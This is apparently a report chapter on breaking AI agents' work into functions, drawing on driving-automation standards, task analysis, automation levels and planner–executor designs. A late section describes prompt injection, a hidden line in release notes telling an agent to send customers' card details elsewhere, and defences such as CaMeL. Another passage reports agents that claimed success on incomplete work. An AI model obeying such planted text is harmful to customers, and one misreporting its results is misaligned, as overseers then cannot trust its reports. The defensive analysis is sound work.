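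The more general reply is that J3016 is a classification and imposes no requirements, so assigning duties is left to the law. SAE International's *Dynamic Driving Task Assessment (DA) Metrics for Automated Driving Systems* (2025) similarly treats performance of the DDT as only a subset of a vehicle's overall operational performance. It describes maintenance and interactions with passengers as important but leaves them out of scope.

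The Law Commissions showed how the law can do that job by recommending that a "user-in-charge", a person in a position to take over from the system, should not face prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself. That person would keep other duties, including arranging insurance, checking loads and making sure children wear seat belts. For journeys with no user-in-charge, the 2024 Act provides for licensed operators. This is a good defence of the standard against Koopman, but it also supports his point, because the lawmakers had to assign the duties themselves.

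The UN rules cover only part of this so far. UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) requires manufacturers to show that the system can safely perform the entire DDT, to run a safety management system and to monitor vehicles after they go on sale. The February session ended without a decision on the priority of remote assistance. For the drafting group's session in October 2026, NHTSA (2026) submitted a paper with possible chapters on remote assistance, emergency responders, behaviour after a crash and fleet maintenance. The group expects to propose at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

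## Methods for breaking an agent's work into functions

SAE International could draw on decades of research on drivers when it listed the subtasks of driving. A counterpart for software agents needs a similar list, and two methods from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, can help. Hierarchical task analysis breaks a job into functions, and function allocation assigns each function to a person, a machine or both.

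### Goals, operations and plans

In the 1960s the psychologists John Annett, K. D. Duncan and their colleagues developed hierarchical task analysis (HTA) to train operators in the steel and petrochemical industries. Automation had reduced the physical effort in these jobs but increased the mental effort of monitoring and controlling machinery. The established method, time-and-motion study, was poorly suited to work that was mostly mental.

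In *Hierarchical Task Analysis* (2003), Annett explains that the method begins with a task's goals instead of a list of activities. In complex work, people reach the same goal by different means on different days, so a list of actions without their purposes can mislead. He recommends stating each goal as a state of affairs that someone can check.

The unit of analysis is the operation, which has four parts: a goal, an input (the circumstances that make the goal active), an action, and feedback (the conditions that show success). In the classic example, a person hammers a nail that sticks out, looks again, and repeats this until the nail is flush with the wood. An operation can contain smaller operations, which should not overlap and should together make up the whole operation.

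In HTA, a plan is the rule for the order of these smaller operations. It may be a fixed sequence, a choice that depends on circumstances, or an instruction to do two things at once. The analyst writes this plan to describe the job, and it may differ from any plan the agent writes for itself.

Annett treats an operation as essentially a function that a person or a machine could perform. HTA therefore suits a scale of automation, because the analyst can describe the work before anyone decides who or what will do it. *Hierarchical task analysis* (Stanton, 2006) lists function allocation, interface design and error prediction among the method's established uses.

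The four parts of an operation resemble a round of the agent loop. In the payments upgrade, the input might be an error message about the renamed refund function, the action an edit, and the feedback a passing test. A tool's result is feedback in Annett's sense only if it shows whether the goal was met. After a release, the tool may return a message that the command finished, which shows only that the action took place. The goal is for customers to be able to pay, and only completed payments show that. Annett thinks people often overlook feedback because they describe tasks as actions ("do x") instead of results ("achieve state x").

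### The upgrade as a hierarchy

Annett's procedure has seven steps. The analyst first decides the purpose of the analysis, then gets everyone with a stake in the job to agree on its goals and how to measure them, and then collects information from sources such as manuals, interviews and accident records. The analyst drafts the hierarchy in the fourth step, then checks it with the same people, picks out the most important operations, and tests ideas for improving them.

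For the web shop, agreeing on the goal would mean replacing "without interrupting sales" with a measurable target, such as a limit on the share of payments that fail. Annett warns that if the people involved can't state their goals in objective terms, the whole analysis may be invalid.

The following hierarchy uses his numbering, in which 0 is the whole job and each further digit marks a lower layer. It has fifteen operations below the top, and twelve of them have no sub-operations.

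- 0 Upgrade the payments library by Friday without interrupting sales. *Plan: do 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order.*
  - 1 Prepare the upgrade. *Plan: do 1.1, then 1.2. If the chosen version drops a payment method, do 1.3, and if the loss is unacceptable, repeat 1.2. Then do 1.4.*
    - 1.1 Find every file that uses the library.
    - 1.2 Choose the version to move to.
    - 1.3 Decide whether the shop can lose a payment method.
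    - 1.4 Decide the order of the changes.
  - 2 Make the new version work in the copy of the code. *Plan: do 2.1, then 2.2. If a test fails, do 2.3 and return to 2.1. Stop when every test passes.*
    - 2.1 Edit the code.
    - 2.2 Run the tests.
    - 2.3 Find the cause of a failed test.
  - 3 Put the new version into service. *Plan: do 3.1, then 3.2 and 3.3 together. If payments fail, do 3.4 and return to 2.*
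    - 3.1 Choose the time of the release.
    - 3.2 Release the new version.
    - 3.3 Watch live payments.
    - 3.4 Restore the old version.
  - 4 Report the result to the company.

Annett distinguishes active goals from latent ones, which someone will pursue only if certain conditions arise. Restoring the old version is a latent goal in most software upgrades. An analyst who watched only successful upgrades would miss it, so Annett tells analysts to ask what might happen as well as what should happen.

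Another analyst could divide the same job differently, for instance by making testing a main operation instead of part of operation 2. *Using role-play and Hierarchical Task Analysis for designing human-robot interaction* (2025) raises the question of why an analyst should give even the nail task two subgoals and not three.

Annett's review gives reasons to doubt the reliability of hierarchical task analysis (HTA). In a small study by Patrick, Gregov and Halliday, students with some training in HTA analysed either painting a door or making a cup of tea. Most did poorly, especially at building the hierarchy, and better training helped but did not solve the problem. Ainsworth and Marshall surveyed practitioners' work and found that only half of the studies stated a rule for when to stop dividing tasks. Annett adds that analysts rarely, if ever, report testing whether their recommendations worked.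 A hierarchy is therefore only one defensible description of a job, and a classification of agents that depended on its exact shape would be fragile.

### When to stop dividing

Choosing where to click in a file is a smaller operation than editing it, and an analyst could go on dividing indefinitely. Annett and Duncan proposed a stopping rule in 1967. The analyst estimates the probability *p* that an operation will fail and the cost *c* of that failure, and stops dividing when

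*p* × *c* ≤ *T*,

where *T* is the largest expected loss that the people responsible will accept.

Suppose, for illustration, that the company sets *T* at £50. One edit in five contains a mistake, but the tests catch it in the copy, and correcting it costs £5. The expected loss for operation 2.1 is 0.2 × £5 = £1, so the analyst can stop there. If the release has a one-in-twenty chance of failing and a failure would cost £20,000 in lost sales, the expected loss for operation 3.2 is 0.05 × £20,000 = £1,000, so the analyst has to break it down further.

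Doing so might suggest a release in two parts:

- 3.2.1 Release to one customer in a hundred. A failure now costs about £200, so the expected loss is 0.05 × £200 = £10.
- 3.2.2 Release to everyone else. If a successful trial reduces the chance of failure to 0.2%, the expected loss is 0.002 × £19,800, or about £40.

Both parts are below the threshold, and the total has fallen from £1,000 to about £50, because the company changed how it releases software. Simply splitting the original release into 25 parts with an expected loss of £40 each would also make every part pass the rule, but without making anything safer. So it makes sense to check the total as well as the parts.

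The case for concentrating on the worst operations goes back to the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis. The variances of independent errors add, and variance grows with the square of the error. If two components have typical errors of 4 and 1, their variances are 16 and 1, for a total of 17. Halving the larger error reduces the total to 5, while removing the smaller one reduces it only to 16.

Annett acknowledges that analysts often have to guess *p* and *c*. For an agent, *p* can also change suddenly when the supplier replaces the language model, and an analysis made for the old model may then stop in the wrong places. The product of *p* and *c* is also the same, £50, for a 20% chance of losing £250 and a 1-in-20,000 chance of losing £1 million, although a small company might survive only the first loss.

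### Which operations count as driving

The agent's dynamic task is a working term for the part of an agent's work that would correspond to the dynamic driving task (DDT). J3016's definition suggests three tests for it:

1. The agent needs the function to reach a goal it already has.
2. The function takes place while the job is under way.
3. The agent performs it on a sustained basis, both between and across events.

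The third test applies to a function as a whole, not to each time it is performed. Overtaking lasts a few seconds, but a driver remains ready to plan manoeuvres for the whole trip. Similarly, an agent may correct only two failed software tests in a week and still have the function of correcting them throughout.

The labels in the table add monitoring and checking to the three kinds of effort in J3016. Here, monitoring means watching for events in the agent's surroundings, and checking means comparing the agent's own work with what the company asked for.

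| Operation | Label | Part of the agent's dynamic task? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Find every file that uses the library | Operational | Yes |
| 1.2 Choose the version | Tactical or strategic | Yes, if the company named none |
| 1.3 Decide whether the shop can lose a payment method | Strategic | No |
| 1.4 Decide the order of the changes | Tactical | Yes |
| 2.1 Edit the code | Operational | Yes |
| 2.2 Run the tests | Checking | Yes |
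| 2.3 Find the cause of a failed test | Tactical | Yes |
| 3.1 Choose the time of the release | Tactical or strategic | Yes, within the deadline |
| 3.2 Release the new version | Operational | Yes |
| 3.3 Watch live payments | Monitoring | Yes |
| 3.4 Restore the old version | Operational | Yes, but J3016 would treat it as fallback |
| 4 Report the result | Checking | Unclear |

Operation 1.3 fails the first test because the agent's goal is not fully specified. The company has asked for uninterrupted sales, but someone still has to decide whether losing a payment method counts as an interruption.

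The choices of version and release time are harder to classify. Both pass all three tests, yet J3016 treats decisions about when to travel as strategic. If the company had said "release on Wednesday at eleven at night", the agent would not have to perform operation 3.1. Under these tests, an agent's task therefore includes more when its instructions are vague, which seems backwards if vague instructions most need a person's attention.

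The final report is hard to classify for another reason. Without the report, the agent could still produce the upgraded shop, and the shop would take payments just as well. But the company can't rely on a result it doesn't know about. Driving has no close equivalent, since passengers can see that they have arrived.

Releasing the new version is classed as operational because it takes a single command, although it has by far the largest expected loss (*p* × *c*) in the example. The label shows an operation's place in the hierarchy but not how much damage a failure could do. Expected loss is a better guide to where to put a human approval.

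The stopping rule can also hide a strategic decision. If operation 1 had a low expected loss, the analyst would leave it whole and probably call it tactical, and nobody would notice the strategic decision in operation 1.3. An analyst who wants to label operations should therefore keep dividing any operation whose parts would need different labels. Annett allows the stopping rule to change when the purpose of the analysis requires it. In a 1982 study of air traffic control, R. Crawley stopped at tasks that controllers could judge as especially demanding or satisfying, because he wanted to know which ones to consider automating.

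### Fitts's list

Once the functions are listed, someone has to decide who performs each one. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control that included eleven statements comparing people and machines. De Winter and Dodou (2011) reproduce them in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, and the table paraphrases them.

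| People appeared better at | Machines of the day appeared better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
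| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Taken literally, the list means that a designer should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. The report itself was more careful and included the caveat that its contributors could not foresee what machines people would build. In 1962 Fitts called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

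A language model fits neither column of the 1951 report's list, because it is a machine that can improvise a correction to the refund code and recall facts about thousands of software libraries, abilities the report assigned to people. The list still helps divide work within the agent between the model and ordinary software. For example, comparing this hour's failed payments with last week's is routine calculation, which a short conventional program can do exactly, every minute, with little computation.

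Some critics saw a paradox in Fitts's list. If engineers can describe a function exactly, they can build a machine to perform it, so people keep only the functions that nobody can describe exactly. Fitts made nearly the same point in 1962. Language models weaken this argument because engineers can now train a model on examples to perform functions they can't describe exactly. This makes it harder to predict where the automated function will fail.

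The list also doesn't cover authority. A model might judge very well whether customers would tolerate losing a payment method, but the company would still be entitled to decide whether to remove it.

### Four stages and ten levels

A designer who follows Fitts gives each function wholly to a person or wholly to a machine. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) instead divides each function into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can then automate each stage to a different degree. The company might choose the following degrees of automation for watching the new release and restoring the old version if necessary.

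| Stage | Work in the payments example | Degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Collect the result of every payment | Fully automatic |
| Information analysis | Compare the failure rate with last week's | Fully automatic |
| Decision | Choose between waiting and restoring the old version | The agent recommends one option |
| Action | Restore the old version | The agent acts after an engineer approves |

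Parasuraman and colleagues described the degree of automation with a ten-level scale adapted from one that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then tells the person. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

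The difference between neighbouring levels can matter a lot. If payments start failing at three in the morning, an agent at level 5 waits for an engineer to wake up while customers can't pay. An agent at level 6 gives the engineer five minutes to object, then restores the old version if nobody does, even if everyone is asleep. But if the alarm is false, it undoes a good release.

The model's main criteria for choosing a level are the effects on the people involved: mental workload, awareness of the situation, the risk of complacency and the loss of skills. The secondary criteria are reliability, the consequences of a wrong decision or action, and the ease of fitting the system in with others. The effects on people come first because the model is for systems in which a person keeps some part of the work.

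The four stages and Michon's levels serve different purposes. Choosing a library version and correcting a misspelt name both involve acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, but the choice of version constrains the correction. A table describing an agent could use both schemes, with the operations from the hierarchy as rows and the four stages as columns. This would be more precise than J3016's single level for a whole feature, but the twelve lowest operations would need 48 entries, and few customers would read them.

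### Requirements for the whole team

Choosing well for each function separately can still produce a bad job for the person. Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, drew five requirements from the research literature. They don't look for one best allocation and instead ask what any acceptable one has to satisfy. In the payments example, the requirements would mean the following:

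1. Each party can perform every function it has. An engineer who has to approve the release must be able to understand the changes.
2. Each party can perform all its functions together. The engineer could judge any one request, but not 300 of them in an afternoon on top of other work.
3. The allocation needs only a reasonable amount of teamwork. Every approval adds a message, an interruption and a wait.
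4. The allocation suits the timing and connections of the work. The agent should not reach a question that only the engineer can answer halfway through a release at midnight.
5. Someone has chosen the allocation deliberately, early in the design.

Designers break the fifth requirement when they automate whatever the technology permits and give people the remaining tasks, which may not form a coherent job. In the payments example, an engineer might get a payment-method decision on Monday, a failed test on Tuesday and an approval on Wednesday night, without ever seeing the whole upgrade.

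Feigh and Pritchett call the work itself taskwork and the coordination around it teamwork. A new division of taskwork creates its own teamwork, so two allocations of the same twelve operations can require different amounts of total effort. In one of their examples, a pilot controls the aircraft's pitch by hand while an automatic system controls the throttle. Speed and pitch affect each other, so the pilot has to compensate for each change the automatic system makes, even though the two functions look separate in a written allocation.

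They also distinguish authority, which means carrying out a function, from responsibility, which means answering for the outcome. Designers often ask only whether a machine can take over authority in expected conditions. People usually remain responsible, so they have to monitor the machine even if no one has listed monitoring as a function. In the payments example, a manager who will have to explain lost sales has a reason to watch the release, whatever her functions in the hierarchy.

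Two companion papers turn these requirements into models and measurements. *Modeling human automation function allocation* (2014) represents the taskwork and teamwork of an airliner's flight deck under a range of allocations. *Measuring human automation function allocation* (2014) then uses computer simulations of the same flight deck during descent to derive measures covering eight issues, including workload and the stability of the work environment. Before choosing an approval rule for the live shop, a software company could similarly replay old upgrades under different rules and count the interruptions and delays.

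### The objection to transferring functions

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject this approach. "MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", a nickname for Fitts's list and its successors. These methods treat automation as substitution, in which a machine takes over a function and everything else stays the same. Dekker and Woods argue that automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a list of who does what misses automation's most important effects. They want designers to ask instead how to make people and machines "get along together".

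The payments upgrade is an example. Before the company had an agent, an engineer edited the fourteen files and knew by Wednesday which changes were risky. If the agent edits them, the engineer who approves the release has to work out what changed and why. Understanding the agent's edits is a new function that does not appear in the hierarchy. It also makes approval harder, although approval is still the engineer's job.

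De Winter and Dodou collect several replies. Gavan Lintern argued that researchers who give up a concrete interest in function allocation can't expect to work with engineers, who have to decide what to build. Sheridan pointed out that no one had yet usefully defined cooperation between people and machines. De Winter and Dodou add that theories of cooperation are barely testable and give designers no clear answer on whether to automate a particular function.

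They also show that the 1951 report anticipated much of the criticism. Its contributors expected pilots who relied on the autopilot to lose some of their skill, and they doubted that people could monitor a complex machine and take over when it broke down. Parasuraman and colleagues, who devised the four-stage model, likewise wrote two years before Dekker and Woods's paper that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". The critics were therefore attacking the literal use of these methods more than the views of the people who devised them.

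De Winter and Dodou's own defence of Fitts's list is weaker. They treat the list as a scientific theory that explains which functions designers have already automated, and they say that in this role it doesn't guide engineering decisions. But Dekker and Woods's complaint is about guidance. The defence doesn't show that designers were right to follow the list's pattern, though they may well have done so for sixty years.

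In an exchange with David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that the models based on stages and levels may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They also agree that researchers should move from artificial situations towards the problems of real operating environments.

A designer can answer much of the objection by repeating the analysis. After giving the editing to the agent, the company would add "understand the agent's changes" to the hierarchy, estimate its *p* and *c*, and ask whether the engineer has time for it. This works for changes the company can foresee. Dekker and Woods could reply that the important changes are the ones it can't foresee. Feigh and Pritchett partly agree, since they say many problems appear only in simulation or real operation.

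J3016 partly reflects the objection. At Level 2, the standard makes supervising the feature part of the driver's role, a job that doesn't exist in an ordinary car. A scale for agents would likewise have to include the functions that automation creates for people as well as those it takes away.

### Recent work on language-model agents

Computer scientists have used a technique similar to HTA, the hierarchical task network, since the 1970s. A planning program uses stored "methods" to divide compound tasks until only primitive tasks remain, which "operators" carry out. *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience* (2026) uses the technique with experience generated by a language model. In one of its examples, moving a package between two places begins with a truck journey to an airport. Each task has preconditions and intended effects, which correspond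 roughly to Annett's input and feedback. A program acts on this hierarchy, whereas people read an HTA. An agent's maker could therefore compare the two and look for operations that the analyst expected but the program doesn't contain.

Once an analyst has counted the functions, they can report the proportion that a machine performs. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) starts from such a ratio, taken from a vocabulary standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission. The paper then separates orchestration, in which an agent turns a user's request into an ordered series of process steps, from execution, in which services and equipment carry out the steps. The separation is useful because a factory could score highly on one and poorly on the other.

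The ratio depends on how finely the analyst has divided the work. If the company keeps operations 1.3 and 3.1 for a person and gives the other ten to the agent, the degree of automation is 10 out of 12, or 83%. If the analyst counts the edits to the fourteen files as fourteen operations instead of one, it rises to 23 out of 25, or 92%, although nobody's work has changed. A manufacturer could therefore improve its score by listing the agent's easy work in more detail.

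Other researchers classify the person's part directly. The survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) uses a five-level Human Agency Scale that draws on work by Shao and colleagues on what workers want and what the technology can do. The scale runs from A1, where the agent completes the task alone, through A3, where the two are equal partners, to A5, where the person drives the work.

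*HAS-Bench* (2026) tests this scale by running the same task at different levels. Each level has a policy that sets the agent's prompt, the channels between person and agent, the events that bring the person in, and the person's authority over decisions and actions. Keeping the task constant is clearly better than comparing different systems doing different jobs. But several things change at once between levels, so a better result at A3 than at A2 would not by itself show whether the person's authority or the agent's new prompt caused it. A single level for the whole task would also be too coarse for the payments upgrade, where the company may want A1 for editing and A5 for the lost payment method.

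Designers seem to use only some of the ten levels. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied the levels to software in which a person and a program both take steps in analysing data on screen. The reviewers found only five of the ten and noted that researchers had explored the higher ones less. At level 5, for example, the program proposes an action and performs it if the user clicks to accept. These results concern data analysis, and designers of coding agents may choose differently.

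*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) draws on the four stages for research teams that include AI systems. It points out that names such as "planner", "critic" and "coder" describe what a component should do but may not specify what it has the right to decide. The same is true of "Choose the version" in the hierarchy for the payments upgrade, since a company could have an agent compare versions but keep the final choice for itself.

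*The generative paradox* (2026) proposes "developmental function allocation", which counts the abilities people gain or lose among the results of an allocation. The designer has to identify in advance the acts that matter for learning, using expert task analysis and knowledge of how beginners fail. A junior engineer who never has to find the cause of a failed test may not learn how the payments code works. The company might therefore leave operation 2.3 to her on some upgrades, even if the agent would finish it in a minute, so that in two years it has someone who can judge whether a release is safe.

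## Planning steps and carrying them out

In the payments upgrade, deciding the order of the changes is tactical and editing a file is operational. The basic agent loop uses one model for both. Some designers instead build a planner, which decides the sequence of steps, and a separate executor, which carries them out. Robot engineers divided their control programs in a similar way around 1990, mainly because a robot's surroundings change faster than it can plan, a reason that applies only partly to software.

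### Robots with three layers

In the early 1980s, most AI researchers expected a mobile robot to sense its surroundings, make a plan, and then carry it out. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes two problems with this approach. Planning took so long that the world could change before the plan was ready. And if one step had an unexpected result, the robot still performed the remaining steps, even though they no longer suited the situation, and a researcher sometimes had to run after it to press the emergency stop button.

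In 1986 Rodney Brooks introduced robots that reacted directly to their sensors, without planning. They moved quickly without hitting things, but their programs became hard to manage as the jobs grew more complex. A few years later at least three groups, working more or less independently, combined planning and reacting in three layers.

In Gat's version, a controller links the sensors to the motors in tight feedback loops that produce behaviours such as following a wall. A sequencer chooses which of these behaviours to run, and a deliberator does slow computations such as searching for a path. Gat sorts the layers by what they store. The controller stores almost nothing, the sequencer stores a record of what has happened, and the deliberator stores predictions.

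Gat's robot Alfred, which competed in a 1993 contest, used a controller, a sequencer and a deliberator. If an obstacle was ahead and to the left, the controller steered right. If the obstacle was straight ahead, the controller had no basis for choosing a side, so it left the choice to the sequencer. In a maze, the deliberator worked out Alfred's position from the turns the robot had made and planned a path.

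*Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent Reactive Agents* (Bonasso, Firby and colleagues, 1997) describes a similar design called 3T. For a repair robot on a space station, for example, the planner lists the tasks: go to the camera site, attach to it, unload a repaired camera and detach. The sequencer has a stored procedure for each task. The procedure for attaching to a hull uses a magnet if the hull contains iron and a gripper if it doesn't. The sequencer ends or replaces an action when an expected event occurs, when time runs out or when the planner sends a changed plan. Routine work may not need the planner, which is the top layer. A robot named Chip picked up hundreds of pieces of trash using only the lower two layers.

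4D/RCS, a design for unmanned military vehicles that Albus, Huang and colleagues set out in a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has eight levels. It plans and reacts at every one of them, with these suggested times:

| Level | How far ahead it plans | How often it replans | Shortest reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servo (one actuator) | 50 ms | 50 ms | 5 ms |
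| Primitive (heading and speed) | 500 ms | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| Subsystem (avoiding obstacles) | 5 s | 500 ms | 200 ms |
| Vehicle (tactics of one vehicle) | 50 s | 5 s | 500 ms |
| Section | 10 min | 50 s | 2 s |
| Platoon | 1 h | 5 min | 5 s |
| Company | 5 h | 30 min | 10 s |
| Battalion | 24 h | 2 h | 20 s |

Turning the steering wheel would belong to the lowest two levels and overtaking to the vehicle level. To plan 50 seconds ahead at 10 metres per second, the vehicle level needs a map that reaches 500 metres. A helicopter flying low at ten times that speed needs a map with about ten times the range. Replanning usually finishes by the time the vehicle reaches the first subgoal of the old plan, so the old plan is replaced before it becomes obsolete.

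### One plan, step by step

*Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner–executor agent for using websites. The planner and executor are separately trained copies of Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to follow the top contributor to a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

1. The planner receives the request and writes a plan in ordinary English: open the contributors section, then identify and follow the top contributor.
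2. The executor receives the plan and the code of the current web page. It turns the first step into a concrete action, a click on a particular link. The plan leaves it some freedom in how to carry out a step.
3. The site returns a new page, and the executor discards page data that it no longer needs.
4. The planner receives the current state of the site, together with the earlier plans and actions, and writes a new plan for the rest of the job. The contributor's name is now visible, so the new plan can include it.

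The cycle repeats until the job is done. The planner receives the resulting page, so it doesn't depend on the executor's account of what happened. But the planner runs again after every action, so each action takes at least two model calls instead of one. Erdogan and colleagues acknowledge that this is slow and suggest letting the executor decide when it needs a new plan.

In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test agents that replan less often. Their planner issues one subgoal at a time. The executor, which they call an actor, keeps choosing actions until it reports that it has reached the subgoal or run into difficulty. The planner runs again only after that report. This saves planner calls, but it relies on the actor to recognise when it is stuck. A time limit like 3T's would help with an actor that neither finishes nor reports difficulty.

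### Planning first or looking before each step

The agent loop in the payments example follows the pattern of ReAct, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper. The model sees each result before it chooses its next action. In ReWOO ("reasoning without observation"), the model instead writes all its tool calls in advance, with placeholders for results that later calls will need. Plan-and-Act also starts with a whole plan but can revise it.

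*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) uses the classical terms for this difference. Offline problem solving computes a complete solution before acting, and online problem solving alternates between acting and observing. Only interacting with the environment can provide new information, so extra reasoning doesn't turn an offline planner into an online one.

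Checking the state before each step adds calls. In the paper's online test, an agent can use four calls to read the task, one to check the state before each step, one to carry out each step, and one to submit its answer. For a job whose shortest solution has ten steps, that makes 4 + 10 + 10 + 1 = 25 calls. An offline planner skips the ten checks, so it cannot detect that a step has failed.

Some systems have an orchestrator, a planner whose executors are agents with loops of their own. For the payments upgrade, one agent might edit the code, another run the tests and a third prepare the release. These systems differ in how much information the orchestrator receives from its subordinates. In Magentic-One, a system from Microsoft, the orchestrator reads their full outputs. *Kaer* (2026) presents a system whose planner receives only a fixed template, and only when a subtask fails. This restriction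 is for security, since a subordinate agent may have read a hostile web page.

### Does a separate planner help?

Erdogan and colleagues tested their agent on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on copies of sites such as Reddit and an online shop. The executors in this table learned from the same training examples, except that the single model learned to work without plans and the last agent also learned to write out its reasoning.

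| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Single model in the style of ReAct | 37.0% |
| Executor with an untrained planner | 23.6% |
| Executor with a trained planner, plan fixed at the start | 43.6% |
| Executor with a trained planner, new plan after every action | 53.9% |
| The same, with written reasoning before each plan and action | 57.6% |

An untrained planner made the agent perform much worse, apparently because its plans didn't suit the websites and caused the executor to make errors. Replanning raised the success rate by about ten percentage points. Written reasoning added six successful tasks out of 165, too few to support a firm conclusion.

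These scores don't isolate the effect of having two components, because the trained planner learned from about 15,000 artificial plans and the single model received no comparable extra training. WebRL, a single-model agent that other researchers had trained by trial and error, completed 49.1% of the same tasks, more than the planner with a fixed plan but fewer than the one that replanned.

Li and colleagues used newer models and also tested each model alone. The next table gives their results on 200 Sokoban puzzles, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back. Each agent attempted each puzzle eight times.

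| Stronger and weaker model | Stronger model alone | Stronger model plans, weaker model acts | Weaker model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 95.4% | 84.2% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | 83.8% | 75.1% | 66.2% |
| Kimi K3 and K2.6 | 68.9% | 57.7% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-9B | 22.6% | 12.0% | 6.2% |

A strong planner helped a weaker actor in every pair, but the strong model did even better alone. Pairing them might still be worthwhile if the weaker model is cheap and makes most of the calls. Li and colleagues gave all agents the same limit on calls but did not equalise the amount of text processed, so we can't tell from the scores whether the saving would justify solving fewer puzzles. The limit also puts agents with a planner at a disadvantage, because each planning call leaves one fewer for moving boxes. In MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with tasks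 such as unlocking doors, Sonnet 5 did not benefit from having Opus 5 as its planner, succeeding 33.4% of the time alone and 33.1% with the planner.

The fairest comparison uses the same model in both roles. With GPT-5.6 Sol as planner and actor, the agent solved 85.0% of the Sokoban puzzles, compared with 83.8% for the same model in a single loop. On MiniGrid, the single loop did better, 54.5% to 53.1%. Li and colleagues also tested four models on OSWorld, a set of 361 tasks in ordinary desktop software, and found that the two designs' overall scores never differed by more than 0.3 points for any model.

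They also trained two smaller models in both designs, with the same training budget. The larger of the two solved 60.1% of the Sokoban puzzles as a single loop and 50.7% as planner and actor. The training method from Plan-and-Act raised the planner and actor's score to 65.4%, but with that method they scored 11.6% on MiniGrid, below the single loop's 18.5%.

So the large gain in 2025 probably came more from training the planner and from fresh plans than from separating the planner. Strong recent models seem to gain little from a separate planner, at least on jobs of this length. None of these tests resembles a week-long upgrade, and a separate planner might matter more when the record of the work no longer fits in a single text.

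### Planners that may not read everything

Prompt injection is another reason to separate the components. An agent that reads web pages or emails may find text in them that an attacker wrote to look like an instruction. For example, the release notes for the payments library might contain a hidden instruction to send customers' card details to another address.

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, keeps the planner from reading untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that a planning model writes a Python program that fixes the order of the work and the tools to use. A second, "quarantined" model reads the untrusted data but cannot influence that order. In the payments example, it could extract the new name of the refund function from the release notes. The hidden line about card details would not change which tools the program calls, but it could still make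 the quarantined model extract the wrong name.

The isolation makes the agent somewhat less able to finish tasks, because the planner has to write its program without seeing what the agent will find. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls this loss "comparatively modest" on AgentDojo, a test set with attacks of this kind, and reports that CaMeL is much more secure than three simpler defences. But AgentDojo's tasks suit this kind of planning. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for these tasks average only 4.9 tool calls, and the planner can usually list the possible cases in advance.

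A desktop is less predictable, since a window may not open or a button may have moved. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* therefore has the planner write a branch for almost every tool call, so the program can observe the screen, verify what is there and then act. The average plan has 41 tool calls, 40 branches and 213 lines of code. According to the paper, the branches close the gap in task success, and the quality of the planner matters most.

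Branches cannot make up for information that the planner, by design, never receives. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) describes a browser agent whose planner decides about one element of a page at a time and never receives the text of the others. It cannot compare values, so it could not pick the cheapest of five flights. This restriction is serious for web shopping but probably minor for filling in a form.

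### Stale plans, lost context and quiet changes

A plan becomes stale when the world changes after the planner writes it. Suppose the planner lists fourteen files on Monday, and on Wednesday a colleague adds a gift-card page that uses the old refund function. The executor completes every step on its list, and the gift-card page breaks on release. Erdogan and colleagues saw a simpler version of this problem on the web, where a search returns nothing and an executor with a fixed plan carries on as if the search had succeeded.

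Gat advised robot designers to accept that components will fail and to design them to detect their own failures, so that a higher layer can respond. This approach doesn't catch steps that succeed at the wrong thing. In one *Kaer* task, about customer complaints, the first plan left out some of the data that the agents needed to read. The agents then reported success on every subtask, so the planner never ran again. Faulty reports cause the same problem. In about a third of the system's failures on trials without an attack, all the agents reported success even though, for instance, a list of failing tests was incomplete or the software still didn't build. Adding a language model to check the agents' outputs improved the results.

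Context can also get lost between the components. *Kaer*'s failure template omits details such as the name of a location, which left some tasks unsolved. The system completed them when the report could include the name, but an attacker might use that detail to reach the planner.

Li and colleagues found that the planner and actor can disagree even when both see the same screen. In one Sokoban puzzle, the actor misread a box's position as one column too far right, so it pushed right twice instead of once and the box got stuck. The researchers found at least one such disagreement in 85% of the failed runs they analysed. That figure alone is weak evidence that disagreements cause failures, because a long run with many handovers is likely to contain one whether or not it matters.

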